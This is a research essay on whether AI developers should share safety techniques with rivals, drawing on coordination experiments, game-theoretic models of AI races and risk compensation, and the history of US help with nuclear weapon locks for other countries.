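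Showing newcomers the group's earlier results made the difference. In three further groups, newcomers did not know those results, and all three groups were at the lowest effort level by the time they had eight members. The pace of growth probably matters too. In a related experiment, Weber let four subjects act as managers and decide when to add people. All four expanded too fast, and effort fell. Two of them started again, grew more slowly, and built groups of 12 with minimum efforts of 6 and 7.

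A safety agreement among AI developers could likewise begin with two or three members and admit others once it had a track record. However, the subjects waiting to join Weber's groups could not affect those already playing, while a developer outside an agreement can still cause an accident that harms its members. Weber also offers no remedy for a group that is already large and stuck at a low level.

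Letting people choose their partners was the most effective remedy. Riedl and colleagues had subjects choose both an effort level and the people they wanted to interact with, and two people interacted only if both agreed. Each person's earnings depended on the lowest effort in their own circle and rose in proportion to the circle's size. Nine of ten groups of eight reached a lowest effort of 7 within the first ten rounds. In groups of 24, average effort over the whole game was 6.8, compared with 1.8 in groups without a choice of partners.

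Exclusion produced this result. In the groups of eight, when someone had made the lowest effort in a subject's circle, and less effort than the subject, the subject cut that person off in 38.5% of cases. Subjects cut off people who had matched or exceeded their own effort in only 0.6% of cases. About 72% of the excluded lowest contributors then raised their effort, and the other subjects let them back in. Cutting someone off immediately lowered the excluder's earnings just over half the time. The later version of the study, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), found that choosing partners helped even when exclusion did not materially affect the excluded person, so lost earnings from being excluded cannot fully explain the benefit.

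Exclusion in this game also removed the low contributor's effort from the minimum that set everyone else's earnings. AI developers cannot count on this effect. Hugging Face could not protect itself from OpenAI's lapse in this way, since it had no part in the test that went wrong. Refusing to deal with a careless developer may still put pressure on it, if it needs its partners more than the savings from carelessness. But other developers remain exposed until it changes its behaviour.

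### Pledges and unknown thresholds

Communication helps players coordinate, though less reliably as groups grow. Devetag and Ortmann report that in a two-person game with two choices, coordination failure disappeared when both players could send messages but remained significant when only one could. Weber notes that large groups still find coordination difficult even when they can communicate.

Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, studied communication and uncertainty about how much effort is enough. In groups of ten, each subject received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. Under the minimum rule, each member had to reach the threshold, while under the sum rule only the group's total counted. Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens a person. Others knew only that it was between 10 and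 20, with every whole number equally likely (under the sum rule, the total needed was between 100 and 200). Subjects first chose without communicating, then chose again in new groups after each had made a nonbinding pledge.

| Rule | Threshold | Average chance of success without pledges | Average chance of success with pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Known | 30% | 90% |
| Minimum | Uncertain | 2% | 15% |
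| Sum | Known | 30% | 60% |
| Sum | Uncertain | 37% | 50% |

When groups knew the threshold and could make pledges, they did better under the minimum rule than under the sum rule. Everyone could see what to do, and no one could leave it to others. 77% of subjects contributed exactly what they had pledged. Uncertainty about the threshold, however, hurt groups far more under the minimum rule. Even when the threshold could only be 14, 15 or 16, the average chance of success with pledges was 46%.

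Average contributions were no lower when the threshold was uncertain, but a few people contributed very little. Under the minimum rule with pledges, 1% of subjects gave fewer than 15 tokens when they knew the threshold. When they did not, 17% gave fewer than 15 and 5% gave nothing. If 5% of people give nothing, about 40% of groups of ten will contain at least one such person. In the experiment, four of the ten groups were certain to fail because someone had contributed less than the lowest possible threshold. Under the sum rule, the other members could have made up much of the shortfall.

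Standard theory predicts nearly the reverse. Under the sum rule, wide uncertainty removes every symmetric equilibrium except the one where nobody contributes, because each person's tokens only slightly change the chance of success. Under the minimum rule, each person's contribution still matters a great deal, so groups could in theory agree on any level from 10 to 20. An earlier experiment by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg did find that uncertainty cut success under the sum rule from 80% to 7%. Their subjects contributed only about half of what they had pledged, while subjects in the experiment by Carlsson and colleagues mostly kept their pledges. The size of the effect under the sum rule is therefore unsettled. The drop under the minimum rule is large and statistically clear, but it comes from a single experiment with about ten groups in each condition.

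### How closely AI development resembles the laboratory

Few companies train frontier models, and they face the same rivals year after year, as the lasting pairs did. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta already make four, and most groups of three in the laboratory did not reach the best outcome. Rivalry may make coordination even harder. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019) found in *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep* that groups with closer social ties coordinated better, mainly because of what members believed about one another, an advantage that companies lack if they distrust each other.

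AI developers also have less information about one another than the subjects did. After every round of Van Huyck's game, everyone learned the lowest effort any player had chosen. Developers can examine their rivals' products and published policies but know little about their internal practices, and outsiders probably learned only after the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI had left its monitors off. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) analyses a weakest-link game in which players know only their own costs, and finds that every equilibrium falls short of what the players could achieve. Honesty is an equilibrium if players can disclose their exact costs, but not if they can signal only that their costs are likely to be low. Detailed disclosure between developers may therefore be much more useful than general assurances.

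No one knows how much testing or monitoring would prevent a catastrophe, so developers are like the groups that faced an uncertain threshold. An agreed standard would give them a definite level to aim for, which may recover some of the benefit of a known threshold. Unlike the experimenters, however, the people setting the standard could not guarantee that the agreed level is enough.

The experiments are too pessimistic in one respect, because they use a strict minimum. AI risk is usually a weaker-link problem, so a careful developer has less reason to give up when a rival does little. But laboratory groups could learn from a bad round and try again, which may not be possible after a catastrophe.

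The subjects also had equal abilities and costs. Low contributors in these games mostly lacked confidence in the others, so pledges and a visible record could be enough to get them to contribute more. Reassurance will not solve the problem for a developer that contributes little because safety costs it more than it costs its rivals.

Finally, no one in these experiments profited from overtaking the others. In Van Huyck's game, a person who drops one step below the rest of the group loses $0.10. A prize of more than $0.10 for being one step lower would make the drop worthwhile at every step from 7 down to 1, so the best outcome, where everyone chooses 7, would no longer be an equilibrium. For an AI developer, the prize might be an earlier release or a larger market share. Economists have since studied this temptation in an experiment where subjects race.

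## Models of AI races in which a rival receives safer methods

A developer in a race can use a safer method to reduce the danger of its work, or it can go faster at the same level of danger. Going faster is called risk compensation. The essay *notes on risk compensation* traces the idea to the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset the car safety improvements of the time by driving more dangerously. The evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where driving slightly faster can decide who wins.

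AI developers may behave more like racing drivers than commuters and use added safety to go faster. If so, a careful developer that gives a careless rival a safety technique could end up with a faster rival and no less danger. This objection goes further than the worry about strengthening a competitor, because the transfer may fail even as a safety measure.

### How a safer method can raise the risk

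The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. A rival chooses its speed of development, c. Each unit of speed brings it a benefit b and carries a danger h, and the rival itself would lose L in a disaster. Extra speed also becomes more and more expensive. The rival picks the c that maximises

bc − c²/2 − Lhc,

which gives c = b − Lh. The total risk of disaster is hc. With b = 10 and L = 100, a safer method has these effects:

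| Danger per unit of speed (h) | Rival's speed (c) | Total risk (hc) | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 2 | 0.16 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| 0.02 | 8 | 0.16 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.09 | 40.5 |

A technique that cuts the danger from 0.08 to 0.05 raises the total risk from 0.16 to 0.25. A cut to 0.02 returns the total risk to 0.16, but the rival is then four times as fast as before. The total risk falls below 0.16 only if the danger falls below 0.02. The rival gains from all these cuts, so its eagerness to accept a technique is no evidence that the technique will reduce the total risk.

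The risk peaks when the rival moves at half the speed it would choose if AI were harmless, or 5 out of 10. A slower rival is holding back a good deal because of the danger, so a modest safety improvement leads it to speed up enough to outweigh the benefit. A faster rival has less speed left to gain, and any improvement lowers the risk.

The result also changes if something other than fear limits the rival's speed. Suppose the rival has only enough chips or money for a speed of 2. Cutting the danger from 0.08 to 0.05 then lowers the risk from 0.16 to 0.10, and cutting it to 0.02 lowers the risk to 0.04. Any cut helps as long as the rival cannot go faster.

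### Making caution cheaper or speed safer

Formal work on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

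If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses

s = µ/(en),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. When µ is 1, two fully hostile teams face a 50% risk of disaster and five face 80%. Halving the enmity between the two teams removes the risk completely.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a gift of safety techniques in their model, but one is easy to add. Each unit of safety lowers a team's score in the race by one unit. A shared technique that halves this loss for every team has the same effect as doubling µ, because skimping on safety then raises a team's score by half as much. For the two hostile teams, the risk falls from 50% to zero. A higher µ never raises the risk in any version of the model, so a technique that reduces the loss for every team causes no harmful risk compensation here.

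The earlier example gave a worse result because its technique made speed less dangerous without making caution easier. A tool that runs safety tests in a day instead of a month makes a developer less likely to skip them, whereas a training method that reduces the chance of each new model going wrong gives the developer less reason to wait. Many real techniques probably do some of both, so a donor should ask which effect is larger.

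In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer AI. In their model, companies choose a point on a curve showing how much safety is possible at each level of performance. A shared breakthrough raises the whole curve. Companies then move along it to higher performance, and competition can cancel the entire safety gain. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the interactive version, says a breakthrough can even increase total risk. It considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because the improvement would have to work at every level of performance and the outcome of the race would have to follow one particular formula.

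Some companies have already reached a level of performance beyond which any increase is prohibitively expensive. Every safety improvement then lowers the risk, because the company cannot use it to go faster. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be in this position, so a shared technique may do the most good there. The same happens in the numerical example if the rival's own loss from a disaster is 10 instead of 100. Danger then hardly slows the rival down, and cutting h from 0.08 to 0.05 lowers the total risk from 0.74 to 0.48.

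*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case. A catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser of the race equally, so in this model both players race as if the risk did not exist, however large it is. The paper presents this as a warning, but the result is favourable to safety transfer, because developers who do not slow down in response to danger have no reason to speed up when a safer method reduces it.

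A developer with no rival can still respond to added safety by building more capable AI. In the main model of *notes on risk compensation*, a single developer chooses a capability level C after others have done an amount S of safety work. It survives with probability e^(−C/S) and values survival at C + k, where k is the value of life without AI. Its best choice is C = S − k. If k and S are both 1, the developer builds nothing and survival is certain. With the same k, the chance of survival falls to 61% when S is 2 and 47% when S is 4.

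This result holds only if the benefits of capability have no upper limit. If they have a limit, more safety work first raises the risk and then lowers it, as happened in aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. A reader of the essay objected that AI developers are not holding back much, so they have little restraint to give up. The author agreed that this was probably true at the time but expected it to change once developers could build systems with enormous benefits and large risks.

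### Small improvements and large ones

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each state's knowledge grows by chance through three levels. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deployment is perfectly safe at the third level, which gives states a reason to wait. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, the paper's measure of enmity, which is less than 1.

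In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, neither state deploys it before reaching the third level. Between about 17% and 20%, they deploy it only if the laggard catches up. Below 17%, they deploy it at every stage. A technique that cuts the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore end all restraint, and only a much larger improvement would make the race safer than it was at 21%. These figures describe the safest equilibrium, so the states could also do worse.

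When enmity is higher, states deploy their most powerful versions even when the danger is greater. A safety improvement is then more likely to help, because states have less restraint to give up in response. Enmity never lowers the risk in this model, so reducing it is always worthwhile.

Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety advances until they add up to a large one. They also suggest working on the safety of a less powerful version of the technology, so that states use it instead of the more dangerous one. *notes on risk compensation* gives similar advice, but adds that there are other good reasons to work on the most capable systems. However, if the rival is going to deploy the dangerous version anyway, withholding a partial improvement leaves everyone exposed to the full danger.

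### Faster safety research makes waiting worthwhile

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model safety as advancing over time. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at which to advance their capabilities, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. A disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits.

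A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest case, a disaster occurs at a constant rate λ whenever AI is ahead of safety. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint, so they race. If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium but racing at all times is not. Between the two cutoffs, the firms may either race or show restraint. The table applies these formulas to two firms that start level with each other and with safety, using the paper's illustrative values of α = 2 and β = 1.

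| Disaster rate when AI is ahead of safety (λ) | Safety research at half of top speed (g = 0.5) | Safety research at nine-tenths of top speed (g = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Restraint | Restraint |
| 0.7 | Either | Restraint |
| 0.4 | Racing | Restraint |
| 0.05 | Racing | Racing |

When safety research is slow, a technique that cuts the disaster rate from racing from 1.2 to 0.4 leads firms to race instead of holding back, raising their risk from zero to a 33% chance of disaster per unit of time. Faster safety research encourages restraint, because firms give up less growth while they wait for safety to catch up. On this model, developers should be more willing to share tools that speed up everyone's safety research than methods that only make racing less dangerous. The model leaves out the firms' own influence on the speed of safety research.

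Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm learns of its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, the rival can build a lead in the meantime. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can then maintain restraint only if the delay before such progress is revealed is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite. For two hostile teams with µ = 2, their formulas give no risk when no team knows any team's capability, a 33% risk when each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk when every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

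The two models differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. AI companies make such choices repeatedly, so the second model probably describes them better. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, so openness is not always safer.

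### How much of the safety gain a race gives back

None of these models gives a realistic size for the effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) attempts to estimate it for three competing companies. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three.

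A company in this race accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. The required reduction is 8.3 percentage points of hazard for each month, and it has three parts:

- 0.25 points because the company prefers to receive its profits sooner
- 0.50 points because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds
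- 7.5 points because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the commercial prize

If one rule set the pace for all three companies, the required reduction would be only 0.25 points. The period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6% instead of 75%.

The prize's estimated effect depends largely on Gan's assumption that racing companies use half their computing power for capability research. Gan chose the strength of the prize's incentive to produce that result. The prize's share of the extra catastrophe risk is also uncertain because it depends on the order in which the causes of that risk are removed. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the companies take into account all the danger they add closes only 39%. The average of the two figures is 65%, which falls to 44% if the chance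 of catastrophe in the race is 25% instead of 75%.

Gan's results on risk compensation are more useful for judging safety transfer. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive at every company would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies didn't speed up. Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

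Most of the gain remains because the companies are already close to their top speed. Even if they spent 95% of their computing power on capability research, the period would shorten only from 18 months to 14.6. When safety research starts out less productive, a safer method can slow the race. At three-quarters of the original productivity, companies spend the maximum of 95% on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 89%. Restoring the original productivity lowers that share to 50% and the chance of catastrophe to 75%, because each month of delay now adds more safety.

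The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the model lets companies choose only one research share for the whole period, so these percentages are not forecasts. Gan's result still shows that a safety transfer can be worthwhile when competition is strong.

### An experiment with a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online to play rival companies in pairs, and analysed 2,888 choices by 338 people. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

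A winner who had ever chosen Unsafe could lose all their earnings to a setback. The chance of a setback was highest for players who had always chosen Unsafe, at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and half that for players who had chosen it half the time.

The researchers expected people to be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. This is mildly good news for safety transfer, since cutting the danger by a third did not make people noticeably more reckless. Self-interested players should have responded to the cut, because in the researchers' simplified version of the game, starting with Unsafe is an equilibrium strategy at 60% but not at 90%. The contrast with the 10% group was larger, though not statistically significant after the first round, so a very large cut in danger might still have an effect. People's general attitudes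 to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

The result in the paper's title comes from an unplanned analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. The effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it was smaller and not significant (p = 0.11) in a version of the analysis that left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

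The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. When a player had just chosen Safe and the two players were level, the odds that the player would switch to Unsafe were about 83% higher if the opponent had chosen Unsafe, enough to turn a 50% chance into 65%. This does not prove that one choice caused the next, because each choice depended on everything that had happened before. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, so the experiment did not test how people behave when one player's disaster harms everyone.

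### Whether to help a laggard catch up

If falling behind makes a developer reckless, helping it catch up might make it more careful. Only a safety technique that also improves capabilities would help it catch up, and developers are least willing to share that kind with a rival.

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, helping a laggard catch up can lower or raise the risk. The effect depends on the laggard's enmity towards the leader multiplied by the chance that the laggard's weaker technology works. When this number is high, the laggard gambles on deploying what it has, because that is its best hope of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner who is too far back to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. Catching up lets it reach the same performance more safely, so the risk falls. When the number is lower, the laggard waits, and closing the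 gap creates a dangerous race where there was none.

Sharing safer methods with a struggling company may add a competitor by keeping it in the race. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. Armstrong and colleagues also find that more teams usually mean more risk. Sharing is therefore attractive if the recipient would stay at the frontier anyway, but it could increase the danger if the recipient would otherwise drop out.

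A donor can also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. Under some conditions the pact enforces itself, because both sides do better by keeping it. The pact addresses risk compensation directly, since a promise to avoid the most dangerous work acts like the cap on speed in the numerical example. But the leader must be able to see whether the laggard keeps its promise, and companies can hide their research more easily than their products.

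The experiment suggests that the leader could help more easily by being visibly careful itself. Players followed their opponents' unsafe choices more consistently than they reacted to their own position. A leader that shares safety techniques but makes unsafe choices itself may therefore lose much of the benefit.

### Which assumptions a donor can check

Whether giving a rival safer methods raises or lowers overall risk depends mainly on whether danger is holding the rival back. Outsiders can get some evidence of this from whether a company delays finished models or stops training runs over safety concerns. OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face attack, for example, and a technique that eased its worries might have shortened the pause. Such pauses have been rare, so models that assume danger does little to restrain the rival have probably been closer to the truth for most of the industry's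 history.

A donor can also estimate whether chips limit the rival, because data centres are hard to hide. But a shortage of chips can reduce safety work as well as speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that divide their spending between safety and performance, and study how the price of computing changes the split. In a similar model in *Safety and performance with competing managers*, more expensive computing makes developers safer only if the cost of keeping a system safe rises quickly enough as the system becomes more powerful. Nobody yet knows whether this is true of AI.

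The size of the improvement also matters, and developers can measure only part of it. They can test how often a technique prevents bad behaviour in today's models, but not how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Enmity and the rival's own expected loss are even harder to measure, because a company can say it fears a disaster without acting accordingly.

The rival acts on the danger it believes it faces, so overconfidence makes risk compensation worse. In the numerical example, suppose a technique cuts the danger from 0.08 to 0.06, but the rival believes the danger has fallen to 0.02. The rival then moves at a speed of 8, and the total risk triples from 0.16 to 0.48. If it knew the truth, it would move at a speed of 4 and the total risk would be 0.24. A donor can reduce this overconfidence by sharing the technique together with evidence of how it fails.

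The recipient may also respond by doing less safety work of its own. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a similar response by companies that build general-purpose models when a weak safety rule applies only to the specialists who adapt those models. The builder can leave more of the safety work to the specialists, and the final product may be less safe than with no rule. A stricter standard that applies to both the builder and the specialists can prevent this and leave both better off. A donor could likewise require the recipient to maintain its existing safety work, which is easier to check than the recipient's motives.

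Finally, *notes on risk compensation* points out that people usually take time to respond to a safety improvement, and that the risk is lower until they do. If a rival can add a technique to a system it is already running, the benefit is therefore immediate, while any extra speed has to wait for the next system.

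## American help with locks on other countries' nuclear weapons

Like a careful AI developer, a government that has found a better way to control its nuclear weapons has to decide whether to share it with a rival. The United States has faced this decision since the 1960s over the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the code.

In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks fitted to all the nuclear weapons that the United States had placed, or would place, with NATO commands, for both American and allied forces (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a mentally disturbed person might try to fire one. Kennedy's advisers knew that the locks could not fully protect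 a weapon once an organised group had captured it.

The locks guard against deliberate misuse, and designers use other methods against accidents. They make weapons one-point safe, which means that a weapon produces no significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off by accident at any single point. They also use insensitive explosives, which are harder to set off by mistake.

A failure of either kind in one country could have harmed all the others. Leaders with minutes to decide might have mistaken an unordered explosion for the start of an attack, and a stolen weapon could have ended up in any city. The risks from different arsenals added up, as in the example of the five AI developers, so this was a weaker-link problem. No accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion has happened, so we can learn from the history whether countries received and used a technique, but not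 how much danger it removed.

### Simple ideas and complex systems

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about sharing nuclear safety techniques with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. Ding argues that the form of help depends on how complex the technique is. A country can share a simple idea by disclosing it, because a competent recipient can work out the rest. Sharing a complex system also requires tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully write down and people pass on by working together. Engineers who want to fit an advanced lock deep inside a weapon have to discuss how that weapon works, and they will do so only with people they trust. On this view, rivals can share complex safety techniques only if their scientists already have a working relationship.

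The United States shared the basic idea of the locks with the Soviet Union. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them in a public speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, and American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would take the same precaution. The Soviet Union later built its own locks, but it is hard to tell how much the American disclosure contributed, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear losing control of a weapon.

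Russia received much more American help after the Soviet Union broke up. American and Russian weapons scientists worked together to protect weapons and nuclear material, and a separate American programme paid to dismantle Soviet weapons.

Pakistan was a harder case for American policy because it was neither a long-standing rival nor a recognised nuclear power. American officials debated sharing security techniques with it after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. According to a *New York Times* report quoted in *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007), many of the government's nuclear experts wanted to offer the locks because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that this would break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law. Others feared that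 the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons.

The United States instead gave Pakistan simpler help, through a secret programme that cost almost $100 million over six years, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (2007). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn lists helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors among the American equipment, and reports that some of it protects warheads and nuclear material. This fits Ding's distinction, because a guard can use night-vision goggles without anyone discussing warhead design.

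The table adds France, an ally that Ding's four cases leave out.

| Country | When the question arose | Channel | What the United States shared | What the recipient did with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1960s | Public disclosure | The idea of the lock | Built its own locks |
| France | 1970s | Secret official talks | Principles of the lock, safety procedures, missile technology | Used the missile help; effect on its locks unknown |
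| China | 1980s and 1990s | Visits and laboratory exchanges | Ways to guard and account for nuclear material, but no locks | Civilian sites adopted them; weapons sites less certain |
| Russia | 1990s | Direct work between laboratories | Help with protecting weapons and material | Adopted much of it |
| Pakistan | 1998 and 2001 | Secret government programme | Equipment and training, but no locks | Used some of the equipment |

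### Advice without designs in France

American help to France stayed secret until 1989, when the political scientist Richard Ullman described it in *The Covert French Connection*, an article based on interviews with more than 100 former officials. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* later compared the article with declassified documents. The documents confirm most of the article but show that the help began in February 1970 rather than 1973. That month, President Richard Nixon decided to assist the French missile programme and to offer advice on nuclear safety.

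The safety talks with France show that even uncontroversial help can take a long time to arrange. Nixon approved the talks in March 1971, and they were less contentious within the government than help with missiles. Officials still had to win over a congressional committee, and the first meeting did not take place until June 1972. American experts could explain the principles of the locks but not the details. This limited what France could learn about American weapons, and the principles alone may have been enough for a country with capable engineers. American officials also saw the talks as a way to learn more about the French arsenal.

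Ullman's best-known finding concerns a different method, called negative guidance. French scientists would explain their plans, and the Americans would tell them whether they were on the right track, without handing over any design. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, discussed this with the French defence minister, Robert Galley, in August 1973. Kissinger believed it would not need the consent of Congress, which the law required for a direct transfer of design information.

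It is less clear how often the Americans used the method. A Pentagon official described Galley's new requests as "essentially dormant" at the end of 1974, and in 1975 Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a senior State Department official, told the French that the law was an obstacle. Ullman thought nuclear cooperation was probably most intense later, under President Jimmy Carter. WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* adds that Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the French president at the time, mentioned the technique in memoirs published in 1991. The Americans therefore probably did use the method, though the released documents do not show when.

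Negative guidance gives away some information with each answer, even though the donor never hands over a drawing. If a recipient is considering eight designs and knows that one of them works, three well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. The recipient then saves the cost of building and testing the other seven, and the French wanted American help precisely to save "time and money". The limits were also hard to enforce. Ullman's interviewees had no confidence that anyone knew what the scientists told one another over lunch and dinner.

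The French also wanted negative guidance on the trigger of a warhead, which would have improved their weapons without making them safer. Negative guidance might be better suited to safety, because if a recipient describes its own lock and the donor points out a weakness, the recipient learns mostly about that lock. But the recipient must first reveal how it protects its weapons, which it is more likely to do for an ally than for a rival.

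France first asked for help with the reliability of its existing missiles, then with multiple warheads, protection against missile defences and the weapon's trigger. Kissinger encouraged these requests but planned to grant little, hoping to draw France closer to the United States and keep Europe divided. When the two governments quarrelled over the Middle East war of October 1973, the more ambitious new requests stalled, but the limited help already under way, including the safety talks and the earlier missile work, continued.

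### Exchanges with China's weapons laboratories

China asked the United States directly for help with permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997, and took part in many of the later nuclear contacts between the two countries. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces these contacts back to a Chinese delegation's visit to Los Alamos in 1978. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site, and he brought home the request for help with the locks.

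The Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused to help China with locks, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. The legal case for refusing seems weaker for China than it later was for Pakistan. The treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and it counts China as a nuclear power because China tested its first bomb in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

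In 1994 Hecker and colleagues at Los Alamos concluded that China had built its weapons mainly to be reliable and relied on strict procedures to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety and insensitive explosives. The group suspected that Russia might by then have helped China with locks. If so, the American refusal to help had only given Russia the chance to supply the technique.

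Chinese weapons scientists said they were particularly interested in weapon safety. Hecker proposed starting with basic science to build trust and including weapon safety among the first subjects. The State Department instead limited the programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and to safeguards, the measures that keep track of nuclear material. Officials from six government bodies supervised it. Joint projects began in 1997. The most important was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of how to combine several technologies into one system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The programme never extended to locks or any other part of a weapon.

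The joint projects with China ended in 1999 because of a congressional investigation led by Representative Christopher Cox. The Cox Report concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads, and newspapers pointed to Los Alamos as the source. The evidence originated with an informant who had approached the Central Intelligence Agency in 1995, before the joint projects started. China then cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and American agencies and Congress also strongly discouraged contact.

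A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah examined the damage and found that China had obtained classified information by espionage, including basic design information on several modern American warheads. The panel said this had probably let China "focus down critical paths" in its own work, which is the same benefit France sought from negative guidance. But it found no sign at the time that the stolen information had improved China's deployed forces, and it said scientific contacts could be valuable for safety. Hecker adds that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos, though unlike the panel, he has an obvious interest in the laboratory's reputation because he ran it.

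An attempt to revive the exchanges failed over the wording of a letter. From late 2003, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research insisted on an official American letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the American weapons agency, wanted to resume the work and could get agreement on "legal", but other officials in the Bush administration would not accept "beneficial" because of the Cox Report. The Obama administration did not put the two statements in writing either.

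Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes did resume. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved the protection of 11 facilities that held large amounts of radioactive material. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint training centre for nuclear security near Beijing. Hecker believes that such work greatly improved security at all of China's nuclear sites, including military ones, which learned from the civilian institutes, but concedes that the Americans do not know how much the weapons complex adopted, because they lost contact with it.

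Losing that contact was probably the worst result of ending the exchanges. The United States gave up one of its few ways to learn about China's weapons programme, along with early discussions about weapon safety and how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Private contacts replaced only part of this. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University programme that brought together experts from both countries between 2014 and 2020, with nuclear terrorism as a main subject. Experts met again at the training centre in July 2026, but NTI (2026), a nuclear security nonprofit, reports that rivalry between the two governments has derailed official work on the subject.

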